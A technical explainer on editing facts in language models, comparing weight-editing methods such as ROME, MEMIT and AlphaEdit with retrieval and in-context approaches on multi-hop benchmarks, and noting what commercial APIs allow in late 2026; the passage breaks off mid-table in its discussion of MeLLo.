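# Editing a language model's knowledge at decoding time: constraint-guided generation with frozen models

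## The task, the terms and what a black-box model exposes

Knowledge editing is the task of making a trained language model answer according to specified new facts while leaving its other answers unchanged. It is needed because developers train a model on text gathered up to a certain date. If a country changes its prime minister a month later, the model still names the old one, and retraining it to correct that one fact costs far too much. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper methods. Some change a small part of the model, while others leave the model as it is and control the text as the model generates it.

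### Weights, prompt and decoding

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If z(v) is the score of token v, its probability is exp(z(v)) divided by the sum of exp(z(u)) over all tokens u. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so a fifty-token answer takes fifty runs.

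The output therefore depends on the weights, the prompt and the decoding procedure. The weights are numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and stay the same from one question to the next. The prompt is the text the model receives. Decoding is the procedure that picks tokens from the probabilities. It may always take the most probable token (most interfaces call this temperature 0), draw at random, or exclude certain tokens altogether.

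A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights, without a prompt that supplies the fact. An editor who wants a different answer can change the weights, put the new fact in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it (in-context editing), or intervene in decoding. *DeepEdit* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) takes the third approach and proposes treating the whole task as text generation under constraints. In-context editing and decoding methods both work on a frozen model, meaning one whose weights stay unchanged.

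### Edits, chains and a worked example

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu et al., 2023) defines an edit as a pair of triples that share a subject and relation but differ in the object, abbreviated (s, r, o → o*). Knowledge editing is then a function that takes a model f and a set of edits and returns an edited model f*. When the model is frozen, f itself never changes, so f* means f together with an outside store of edits, called the edit memory, and the procedure that consults it. *PokeMQA* (Gu, Zhou et al., 2023) fills its edit memory by turning each triple into an English sentence with a fixed template, so that a program can search the memory for sentences relevant to a question.

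Recalling a single new fact is a weak test of an edit, because other facts may depend on the new one. A multi-hop question requires a model to chain several facts, where the object of each fact is the subject of the next. The question names only the first subject, and the model must work out the rest. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the question "The writer of the novel 1984 died in which continent?" and two invented edits, that George Orwell died in Bucharest and that Bucharest is in North America.

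| Hop | Chain before the edits | Chain after the edits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1984, writer, George Orwell | 1984, writer, George Orwell |
| 2 | George Orwell, city of death, London | George Orwell, city of death, Bucharest |
| 3 | London, continent, Europe | Bucharest, continent, North America |
| Answer | Europe | North America |

The first hop in this example has no edit, so the model must supply Orwell's name from parametric knowledge and then set that knowledge aside at the next hop. The second edit, (Bucharest, continent, Europe → North America), concerns a city that does not occur in the old chain, and it becomes relevant only after the first edit has taken effect. A model that ignores both edits answers "Europe", and so does a model that accepts the first but overlooks the second, since the real Bucharest is also in Europe. An observer therefore cannot tell from the wrong answer alone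 where the reasoning failed.

Invented facts are useful here because they are absurd. No training text places Bucharest in North America, so a model is unlikely to get the right answer from its parametric knowledge, though it could still guess correctly among seven continents. Zhong and colleagues built the MQuAKE benchmark, which contains 9,218 such counterfactual instances, with two to four hops each, and another 1,868 based on real changes between the April 2021 and April 2023 versions of Wikidata, a public database of facts. They kept only chains whose unedited facts GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, could already recall, so that its failures could be attributed to the edits and not to gaps in its ordinary knowledge. They also varied how many instances contribute edits at once, from one to 3,000. A method with a large edit memory has to find two relevant sentences among thousands.

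### How to tell whether an edit worked

Researchers usually judge knowledge edits by four criteria, which *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines formally. Reliability is the share of edited prompts for which the model's most probable output is the new answer. For example, if an edit changes George Orwell's place of death to Bucharest, the model should answer "Bucharest" when asked in which city he died. Generalization applies the same test to paraphrases, such as "What city was Orwell in when he died?"

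Locality means that an edit leaves unrelated answers unchanged. For example, the edited model should still answer Paris when asked where Oscar Wilde died. The definition compares the edited model with the original model, not with the truth, so an old error that survives the edit counts as a success. Freezing the weights does not guarantee locality, because a search that retrieves the wrong sentence from the edit memory, or a rule that bans the wrong token, can spoil an unrelated answer just as a weight change can.

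The fourth criterion, portability, measures whether the edit carries over to facts that follow from it. Ren and colleagues include aliases, causal relationships and reversed relations. Since Orwell's real name was Eric Blair, a model with good portability also places Eric Blair's death in Bucharest. Besides the four criteria, they test general abilities with sets of mathematics problems.

Multi-hop questions are a demanding form of the portability test, and papers commonly report two measures of success on them. One is multi-hop accuracy, the share of questions whose final answer is right. MQuAKE supplies three phrasings of each question. Zhong and colleagues count an instance as correct if the model answers any of the three correctly, while Wang and colleagues score only the first. If a method got each phrasing right 40% of the time and its errors were independent, it would score 78% under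 the first rule and 40% under the second. Errors on paraphrases tend to be correlated, so the real gap is probably smaller, but figures from the two papers are not directly comparable.

Hop-wise accuracy is stricter. Gu and colleagues noticed that models sometimes reach the right answer through an outdated fact and a non-existent one that happen to cancel out, so they count a question as solved only if the model's written chain of intermediate answers exactly matches the correct one. In the Orwell example, the correct chain is George Orwell, Bucharest, North America. A model that says Orwell died in New York earns a point for multi-hop accuracy but not for hop-wise accuracy. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure works only for methods that break the question into steps and write each intermediate answer in a machine-readable form.

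### What each method needs from the model

A frozen model's weights stay unchanged, but they may still be readable, as in a downloaded open-weight model. A black-box model can be used only through an interface, without access to its weights or internal activations. Interfaces differ considerably in what they return.

| Access | What the caller can do | Editing methods this permits |
|---|---|---|
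| Text only | Add facts to the prompt, read the answer, ask again | In-context editing, with or without a search of the edit memory; checks on reasoning steps, with a fresh request for each step |
| Text plus continuation from a chosen prefix | Cut an answer off after one step, replace the step, let the model carry on from there | Constraints on reasoning steps in their original form, as in DeepEdit |
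| Token bias or output schemas | Raise, lower or ban listed tokens throughout an answer; prescribe its format or permitted values | Fixed bans; closed lists of answers |
| Log-probabilities of the top few tokens | See how strongly the model favours the leading candidates | Ranking of candidate answers; tests of the model's confidence; rough approximations of probability shifting |
| Full next-token distributions, with control over the choice | Recalculate every probability before picking a token | Shifting probability towards the new fact; bans that depend on the text so far |
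| Weights | Read and change anything inside the model | ROME, MEMIT and other weight editors, besides everything above |

An interface may return log-probabilities but not support continuing from a prefix, or the reverse, so the rows are not strictly ordered.

The row for full distributions matters most for methods that compare the model's next-token probabilities without the new fact in the prompt (the prior distribution) and with it (the context distribution). A list of the twenty most likely tokens covers only a small part of a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and may omit the token an editor cares about. DeepEdit avoids this problem by working on whole reasoning steps. Wang and colleagues present it as applicable to any black-box model, since it needs neither weights nor token probabilities. That is a fair description of the algorithm, but their code may no longer run with the commercial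 models of late 2026.

### What the commercial interfaces allow in late 2026

Support for continuing text from a prefix has declined the most. Wang and colleagues tested DeepEdit on two commercial models, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, through OpenAI's Completions interface. The interface continued whatever text it was sent, so a researcher could replace the last step and send the text back. OpenAI later labelled the interface "legacy", said it had no plans to release new models there, and withdrew text-davinci-003 on January 4, 2024. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gave September 28, 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. OpenAI's chat interface takes a list of messages and returns a new one, and its reference page, *Create chat completion*, lists no parameter for continuing a half-written message.

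Anthropic used to offer the feature under the name "prefill". Its guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* explained how a developer could write the opening words of a reply and have Claude continue from them. On Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, the same request can return an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Google Cloud's *GenerationConfig*, as it stood in March 2026 before the release of Gemini 4, lists the generation settings and has no field for a prefix. Google may still accept one, because a prefix would be sent with the messages rather than the settings.

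A step-checking method can get round the loss by putting the question and the accepted steps into a new message and asking for one more step. This keeps the search procedure but changes the prompts, so Wang and colleagues' results were measured under different conditions. They also set the temperature to 0 to keep randomness low. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, the company's leading model when it came out in September, does not accept custom temperatures. Haiku 5.5 can also reject the setting.

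OpenAI's chat reference still documents token bias, a parameter that adds a number between -100 and 100 to the logit of any token the developer lists. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, adding 5 multiplies a token's odds against every unlisted token by about 148. That is a soft constraint, one that makes some outputs less likely without excluding them. A bias of -100 is in practice a hard constraint, one that makes an output impossible. But OpenAI warns that support differs between models, especially newer reasoning models, which generate a stretch of working before they answer. Microsoft, which also serves OpenAI's models, listed token bias as unsupported on reasoning models in August 2025. OpenAI's migration guide for the newer family, *Using GPT-6*, does not list token bias among the parameters that developers must remove, so developers would have to test whether it works on those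 models. Google's settings include penalties for repeated tokens but no bias for chosen ones.

Some APIs return log-probabilities. OpenAI's chat reference allows up to twenty alternatives per position, but GPT-6 Astra returns none. Three GPT-6 and 6.1 models can run with reasoning switched off (GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna), and for these the migration guide requires developers to drop the log-probability parameter only when reasoning is on. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released on November 17, reject requests to switch reasoning off, so they return no log-probabilities either if the same rule holds for them. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for the chosen token and its main alternatives on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, and the March 2026 settings still include them. However, a user reports on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs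 support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, that a newer interface omits the fields. Anthropic's release notes from September 23 to November 9, 2026 mention neither log-probabilities nor token bias, so an editor who needs either cannot count on Claude.

Output schemas are the one form of control that all three companies support. A schema formally describes the answer's structure, such as a record with one field for the reasoning step and one for the answer. OpenAI offers schemas on GPT-6, and Google's settings also accept them. Anthropic guarantees that the inputs Claude passes to outside tools conform to a schema, and Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* shows how to constrain Claude's replies in the same way. Schemas help only modestly with knowledge editing. If a schema permits only the names of continents, it prevents a rambling answer to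 the Orwell question but still allows the wrong answer, "Europe". Restricting the schema to "North America" produces the right answer even if the model has not used the edit.

The change that most directly affects step-level methods is in how much of a model's reasoning a developer can see. The models of 2023 wrote their steps into the answer, where a program could inspect them. OpenAI now withholds its models' raw reasoning and offers an optional summary. Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks; on Haiku 5.5 a developer can request a summary, and on Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 the reasoning is always on. Google has a setting that returns the model's thoughts, but only "when available". *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) explains that a developer may therefore hold an encrypted copy of the full reasoning but be able to read only summaries of it.

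A program that asks such a model for the second hop of the Orwell question can check the sentence that comes back, but not the hidden reasoning before it, in which the model may already have gone from Orwell to London to Europe. The program also cannot easily edit earlier messages. If a developer edits one and then sends back a later reasoning block, Claude Fable 5.2 responds with an error, and GPT-6.2 discards the reasoning that followed the edited passage. Discarding it may help an editor, since this removes reasoning based on the old fact, but the model then reasons afresh, and the new reasoning is also hidden.

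## How weight editing works and where it fails

A developer who has a model's weights can avoid the limits of commercial interfaces by changing the model itself. The most studied family of weight-editing methods, called "locate-then-edit", look for the part of the network that recalls a fact and change some weights there so that the model gives the new answer when run normally.

### The feed-forward layer as a key-value store

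Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, a token has a hidden state, a list of thousands of numbers, and two components add to it. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network processes each token separately. The feed-forward network has two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. The first matrix and the nonlinear function turn the hidden state into a vector k. The second matrix, W, multiplies k, and the layer adds the result, Wk, to the hidden state.

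*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats W as a store of keys and values. A key k represents a subject, and the value v = Wk carries what the model recalls about it. If the columns of K are the keys and the columns of V are the corresponding values, then WK ≈ V. For George Orwell, the key arises at the last token of his name, and the value includes the information later layers use to produce "London" when a prompt asks where he died. All the pairs share one matrix, so changing Orwell's value also shifts the values of similar keys.

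### Choosing the layer

To choose a layer, Meng and colleagues used an experiment called causal tracing. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded every hidden state. They ran it again with random noise added to the input vectors for the subject's name, which made the right answer, "Seattle", less likely. Then they ran it a third time with the noise but restored one hidden state to its recorded value. If the probability of "Seattle" rose, that state evidently carried information about the answer.

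Averaged across 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with at most 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve facts as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

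For GPT-J, averaged tracing results point to layer 6, the default described in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). But tracing is a weaker guide to editing than this suggests. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2023 paper and later work for the finding that depth hardly affects whether an edit succeeds on the edited fact. Depth does matter a great deal for multi-hop questions, though.

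### Computing the new value and changing the weights

Meng and colleagues named their editing method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Suppose we want to edit a model so that it gives Bucharest as the place where Orwell died. ROME first computes a key for Orwell, k*. It puts 50 short random texts in front of his name, runs the model on each, and averages the vectors that reach W at the name's last token.

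The next step is to find the target value, v*, still without changing any weights. An optimiser searches for a vector that makes the model complete "George Orwell died in the city of" with "Bucharest" when the vector replaces the layer's output at that token. The objective also penalises changes to the model's continuation of "George Orwell is a", so that the model still describes him as a writer.

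ROME then replaces W with the matrix Ŵ that minimises ‖ŴK − V‖, the error on the existing pairs, subject to the constraint Ŵk* = v*. The problem has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here C = KKᵀ describes how ordinary keys are distributed, and ROME estimates it from Wikipedia text. The numerator of Λ is the difference between the desired value and the current one. The correction is a column multiplied by a row, which makes it a rank-one matrix and gives the method its name. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times the scalar k*ᵀC⁻¹k, which is large for keys that resemble Orwell's and close to zero for most others.

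The constraint exactly fixes one layer's output for one averaged key, but it does not fix the model's answer. If a paraphrase produces a different key, or if the model reaches Orwell without reading his name, the constraint guarantees nothing. In the paper's own test on zsRE, a set of factual questions with paraphrases, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer for 99.8% of the edited statements, against 22.2% without editing.

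### From one fact to thousands

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT to insert thousands together. MEMIT minimises the squared error over old and new pairs jointly, which leads to the update

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where K₁ holds the new keys and R the gaps between their wanted and current values. C₀ stands for the existing keys, multiplied by a weight that is typically 15,000. A larger weight protects old facts better and fits new ones less closely. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the main difference between the two objectives: ROME imposes the new fact as an equality, and MEMIT relaxes the equality to least squares. It is the same choice as between a hard and a soft constraint, except that it applies to a vector inside the network and not to the text.

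MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, from 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It computes the hidden state that layer 8 should produce and edits layer 3 to close a sixth of the gap. It then reruns the model and edits layer 4 to close a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 zsRE facts into GPT-J this way. The edited model produced 96.7% of the new answers on the original questions and 89.7% on paraphrases. Its accuracy on unrelated questions barely changed, from 27.0% to 26.6%. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row produced only 21.0% of the new answers and reduced accuracy on unrelated questions to 0.9%.

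AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2025, projects a MEMIT-style update onto the null space of the existing keys, meaning the directions in which those keys have almost no component. If Δ is the update before projection, P the projection and K₀ the matrix of existing keys, then ΔPK₀ ≈ 0, so the layer's output for those keys hardly changes even when Δ is large. A threshold determines which directions count as part of the null space.

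Many comparisons also include two other weight editors, MEND and WISE. MEND trains an auxiliary network that turns the fine-tuning gradient for a new fact into a weight update. WISE stores new facts in additional parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

### Why edited facts failed in chains

By 2023, weight editors did very well on the facts they had edited, but MQuAKE showed that edited models mostly failed multi-hop questions that depend on those facts. Zhong and colleagues later corrected a conflict between edits in their test set, and the failure is just as severe in the corrected figures. GPT-J answered 40.5% of the multi-hop questions before editing and 7.4% after editing with ROME, although it could state 88.3% of the edited facts when asked about them individually. With MEMIT, it stated 96.2% of the edited facts and answered 7.0% of the multi-hop questions. Prompting the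 model to write out its reasoning raised ROME's score to 19.9% and MEMIT's to 11.8%. On real changes from Wikidata, ROME-edited GPT-J stated every edited fact but answered only 0.3% of the multi-hop questions, or 11.3% with written reasoning.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*. They translated GPT-J's hidden states into words at each layer as it processed two-hop questions. At the last token of the question, the unstated intermediate subject was most prominent in layers 15 to 17 and the final answer in layers 21 to 24. Suppressing the intermediate subject in the feed-forward outputs made the right answer less likely, mainly in layers 17 to 21.

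To answer "The writer of 1984 died in which city?", GPT-J, on this account, works out "Orwell" about halfway through its layers and then looks up his place of death in deeper ones. ROME's edit is in layer 6 and responds to the key that arises when the model reads Orwell's name. The question does not contain the name, and by the time the model has inferred it, layer 6 has already run, so the deeper layers still supply London. He et al. call this problem "hopping too late", a phrase from a 2024 paper by Biran et al. The account also explains why written reasoning helps. Once the model has written "Orwell", it reads the name as text and the edit can take effect.

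Zhang and colleagues tested the account on two-hop questions, using PMET, a close relative of MEMIT, to edit facts in GPT-J. The edited model answered 64.3% of the questions correctly when the edited fact was the first hop, whose subject the question names, and 2.9% when it was the second.

### Editing deeper layers

The obvious fix is to put the new fact into the deeper layers too, as Zhang and colleagues do with IFMET. It first edits the shallow layers in the usual way, then edits deeper ones with a two-hop prompt, such as one that refers to Orwell as the writer of 1984. On 3,000 MQuAKE instances, with written reasoning, IFMET averaged 31.01% accuracy, compared with 17.04% for PMET. On a smaller set without written reasoning, IFMET scored 28.4% and PMET 15.9%. Using two-hop prompts on shallow layers scored 15.1%, and using single-hop prompts on deeper layers scored 17.7%, so the gain depends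 on combining two-hop prompts with edits to deeper layers.

The test may favour IFMET. Each two-hop prompt needs a fact that leads to the edited subject, and Zhang and colleagues took these facts from MQuAKE's own triples, so the edits may have used some of the same facts as the test questions. Outside a benchmark, people can refer to Orwell in more ways than an editor can prepare prompts for.

Redundant Editing, a simpler repair proposed by He and colleagues, applies ROME to several layers independently and loads all the edited layers into one model. On two-hop questions in which one fact had changed, GPT-J's average accuracy rose from 16.1% with an edit in layer 5 to 31.6% with edits in six layers between 5 and 20. The entire gain came from edits to the second hop, where accuracy rose from 3.9% to 39.8%. Accuracy fell from 28.3% to 23.3% for edits to the first hop.

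On 100 instances from CounterFact, a set of invented facts, the score for leaving neighbouring facts unchanged dropped from 76.3 to 17.0, and the fluency score fell by more than half. He et al. attribute this to an overly strong signal that drowns out other information in the hidden state. That is plausible, since each of the six edits is strong enough to produce the new answer by itself, whereas MEMIT divides a single change among its layers.

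### Why small changes can do wide damage

Repeated editing can also damage neighbouring facts and undo earlier edits. In experiments on GPT-J with 2,000 CounterFact examples, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that MEMIT steadily damaged neighbouring facts when it inserted facts one by one, though it lost only about a third as many earlier edits as ROME.

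Ren and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. They collect a layer's output for n = 100,000 texts and find its principal directions, the axes along which the outputs vary most, then next most, and so on. Each direction k has a singular value σ_k, and the unedited model's typical signal along it has size σ_k/√n. If an edit moves the output by c_k along that direction, the relative change is

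R_k = √n|c_k| / σ_k

When R_k is above 1, the edit is larger than the original signal. In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value is about 194 and the smallest is about 0.0000034. A shift of 0.01 along the strongest direction gives R_k ≈ 0.016, while the same shift along the weakest gives more than 900,000.

The argument assumes that the model's outputs vary very little in some directions, which Ren and colleagues call dimensional collapse. It also assumes that each edit is small enough for a linear approximation and that the principal directions stay roughly stable while the edit takes effect. If successive edits also push in the same direction, R_k grows in proportion to their number. Ren and colleagues present that as a worst case, but they also find that the weak directions drift quickly during sequential editing, which may make matters worse than the formula predicts.

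The measurements only partly support the theory. Larger relative changes correlated with lower reliability for MEMIT (a rank correlation of −0.96) and ROME (−0.86), but for AlphaEdit the correlation was −0.20 and not statistically significant. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, a single AlphaEdit edit pushed R_k above 1 in 4,095 of 4,096 directions in most of the layers measured. Yet after 100 such edits, the model's average score on mathematics tests had fallen only from 53.47% to 53.12%. A model can evidently still work when R_k is large, and Ren and colleagues say that a large R_k indicates a risk but does not directly imply failure.

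For Llama-3.1-8B, the average size of the change in layers 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 is identical to two decimal places for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, even though the three methods compute different updates. Some of the change reported in the tables may therefore come from the measuring procedure rather than the edits.

### Sequential edits against a retrieval baseline

The behavioural results do not depend on this theory. Ren and colleagues inserted the zsRE facts into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one after another and tested the model after the last insertion. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged whether each answer matched the reference, and its verdicts matched human judgments in 96% of 250 sampled cases. The table shows percentages.

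| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| ROME | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 2.8 | 2.5 | 10.3 | 2.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| SCR | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 |

AlphaEdit is the only weight editor that kept most of its edits. Its reliability was 69.49%, but its portability was only 8.58%, so the model could usually repeat a new fact but seldom use it. ROME's reliability fell from 73% after 10 edits to 2% after 50, and MEMIT's fell from 71% after 500 edits to zero after 1,000. ROME also failed on the larger Qwen3-14B, where it scored 68.5% for single edits and 0.1% for the whole sequence. On Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, even AlphaEdit scored close to zero after sequential editing.

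MEMIT succeeded at 10,000 facts when it solved for all of them in one batch, but collapsed when Ren and colleagues added a separate update for each fact. A developer could avoid the build-up of updates by keeping the original weights and recomputing the whole batch whenever a fact changed. This would require storing the full list of edits, which is effectively an edit memory.

Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR) leaves the weights unchanged. It searches a store of new facts, filters the results and puts the relevant facts in the prompt, so it is in-context editing with a search step. Its win is evidence against weight editing but not for constrained decoding, because SCR doesn't constrain decoding and the model can still ignore the retrieved facts. Ren and colleagues also gave SCR's retrieved facts to the edited models. With the full set of edits, AlphaEdit plus retrieval averaged 48.6%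 over the four criteria, while SCR alone averaged 55.7%, so the changes to the weights made retrieval less effective.

The unedited model scores 14.3% in the locality column, but by the formal definition it would score 100%, because it always agrees with itself. This indicates that the judge compared answers with reference answers. A separate check compared them with the original model's exact output. After sequential editing, AlphaEdit preserved 1.3% of unrelated answers and SCR preserved 46.0%. SCR therefore changed the wording of more than half of the unrelated answers, even though it does not change the model's weights.

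Ren and colleagues also tested events that involve several related facts. On Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaEdit reached 14.2% portability after sequential editing, while SCR reached 53.0%. The comparison somewhat favours SCR, because SCR received the original description of each event, while the weight editors received triples that GPT-4o had extracted from that description.

### Edits that do not survive reasoning

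Weight editing fares worse on reasoning models. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AlphaEdit averaged 24.16% over the four criteria after sequential editing, while SCR averaged 60.19%. ROME also destroyed the model's general abilities. The model's accuracy in mathematics fell from 53.47% to 50.73% after 10 edits and to zero after 100.

Ren and colleagues examined some of the failures. In one, the edit made "Hornax" the constellation that contains the star Tau Herculis. The edited model began its reasoning with Hornax, but then treated it as the star's name and returned to the old answer, Hercules. In another, the edit made Dagobert the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The model wrote "Dagobert?", then "Wait, no", and settled on Clovis I, a Frankish king who is neither the new answer nor the true one. The paper doesn't report how often each kind of failure occurs. The cases show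 how an edit can succeed at the first token and still fail, because a reasoning model has hundreds of tokens in which to recall facts that conflict with it.

This weakness was easy to miss under earlier test procedures. Many papers used teacher forcing, in which the evaluator supplies the correct beginning of an answer before checking the next token. If a tokenizer splits "Bucharest" into two tokens, the evaluator gives the model the first before scoring the second. Yang and colleagues criticised this practice in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), and Ren and colleagues avoided it by letting the model generate its whole answer.

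### Do edited models understand the new fact?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) make a more basic criticism in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* They argue that editing methods create shortcuts from a subject to an answer and bypass the meaning of the sentence. One of their examples changes the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The edited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended, but it also completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". It gives "English" for both prompts even if the edit inserts the negative sentence instead. The performance of all nine methods they tested collapsed on negated prompts, across four datasets.

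This result is unsurprising, because the procedure for computing v* rewards the new answer after an affirmative prompt but has no term that penalises the same answer after "is not". The test is also easy to pass, since any other language would be a correct completion. Liu and colleagues then asked edited models whether statements of the new facts were true or false. Performance dropped substantially for every method, which suggests that much of the measured success came from making one word more likely.

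Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, look for side effects that ordinary test questions miss. They add random noise to a prompt's input vectors and compare the model's final hidden state before and after editing. GPT-2 XL edited with AlphaEdit produced 99.6% of the edited facts but scored only 67.7 for stability, where 100 means no change. Some of that change may be legitimate, because the edit should also affect slightly altered prompts about the same fact. Their remedy, EVK-Align, penalizes changed predictions on the noisy prompts while the editor searches for the new value. They report better preservation with no loss of editing accuracy. But the penalty does not address negation, because it protects the model's earlier predictions and does not teach the model what the new fact implies.

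### What weight editing still offers

The main advantage of weight editing is that the edited model answers as fast as the original and needs no edit memory, search or checking program around it. In tests by Ren and colleagues, AlphaEdit took about 14 seconds to insert a fact, while SCR took almost no time. With 1,000 edits, SCR then took 1.75 seconds to answer a question, compared with 0.83 for the AlphaEdit model. At those rates, AlphaEdit needs almost four hours for the edits and makes up the time after roughly 15,000 questions, a modest number for a busy service. However, the AlphaEdit model gave the new answer on 74.0% of the edited prompts, compared with 84.8% for SCR.

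Ren and colleagues say weight edits may still work under carefully controlled conditions or with better regularisation, meaning stronger limits on how far the weights can move. They describe their geometric theory as a falsifiable hypothesis and SCR as a reference point more than a direct competitor.

*SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also acts inside the network but leaves its weights unchanged. It identifies internal features linked to a fact and adjusts the model's activations when a prompt triggers similar features. Liu, Zhong and colleagues report that general abilities remained intact after 3,000 sequential edits, while existing methods deteriorated. SCAN is more complex than a model with edited weights because it has to compare the features of each new prompt with those of its stored edits. It also cannot work on a black-box model.

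## Finding the new facts a question depends on

A program must supply a frozen model with the edited fact every time a question depends on it. The program searches an edit memory for that fact, and any constraint on the output can enforce only the facts the search finds. If the memory holds 3,000 facts and the search misses the one about George Orwell's death, later checks can't compare the model's answer with that fact.

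### Putting every fact in the prompt

The simplest methods don't search for facts. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tests a baseline called in-context editing (ICE), which puts one sentence before the question. For an edit to Orwell's place of death, that sentence would be "Imagine that Bucharest would have been the city where George Orwell died."

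IKE (in-context knowledge editing), which Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2023, adds worked examples to the prompt. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes three kinds. "Copy" examples show the model giving the new answer, "update" examples prompt for that answer in different words, and "retain" examples concern a similar fact that the edit should not change. IKE picks the examples by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

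This works well with a single edit. In the 2025 paper's test on zsRE, Llama-2-7B with IKE scored 99.6% for reliability and 99.2% for generalization. It scored only 64.1% for locality, so the long prompt changed many unrelated answers despite the "retain" examples.

Putting all the edits into one prompt fails when there are many, because a transformer stores intermediate vectors for every token it has read and eventually runs out of memory. When Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, IKE ran out of memory at 100 edited questions and ICE at 1,000. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tries to replace IKE's editing prompt with a much shorter one that has the same effect, which would allow more edits before memory runs out.

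Newer models accept far longer prompts. The largest set of edits in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* has 7,252 distinct facts, or roughly 110,000 tokens at fifteen tokens each, and several current models can read that much. But the developer would pay for those tokens on every question, and models tend to use a fact less reliably when the prompt contains many others. *EVEDIT* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gave Llama-2-7B descriptions of events instead of single facts and scored its answers from 0 to 1 for consistency with them. The score was about 0.35 with no description in the prompt, 0.739 with one, 0.662 with ten and 0.495 with 59, the most that would fit.

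Most later methods therefore search the edit memory and show the model only what seems relevant. This resembles retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before answering. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the two by purpose: retrieval-augmented generation supplements what a model knows, while in-context editing should override particular facts and leave the rest unchanged. The two work in much the same way, but retrieving an unneeded edit is usually more harmful than retrieving an unneeded document because the edit may overwrite a correct answer.

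### MeLLo and the Orwell question

A multi-hop question rarely resembles the edits it depends on. The question "The writer of the novel 1984 died in which continent?" contains neither "Orwell" nor "Bucharest", so searching with the whole question may miss both edits. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues proposed MeLLo (Memory-based Editing for Large Language Models) together with the MQuAKE benchmark. MeLLo breaks the question into parts and searches once for each.

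MeLLo stores each edit as a sentence and computes its embedding in advance. The model then works through a loop:

1. It writes the next sub-question.
2. It gives a tentative answer from parametric knowledge.
3. A search program returns the stored sentence whose embedding is closest to that of the sub-question.
4. The model judges whether the sentence contradicts the tentative answer.
5. If it does, the model revises the answer to fit the sentence. Otherwise it keeps the answer and goes on to the next sub-question, or gives the final answer.

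The loop needs no training or access to weights or probabilities, but the model must be able to follow a long, fairly intricate prompt. Zhong, Lu and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct often strayed from the prompt's format and produced irrelevant text.

Wang and colleagues ran MeLLo on the Orwell question with text-davinci-003, and it failed as follows.

| Sub-question | Tentative answer | Retrieved fact | Contradiction found | Answer kept |
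|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote 1984? | George Orwell | George Orwell died in the city of Bucharest | No | George Orwell |
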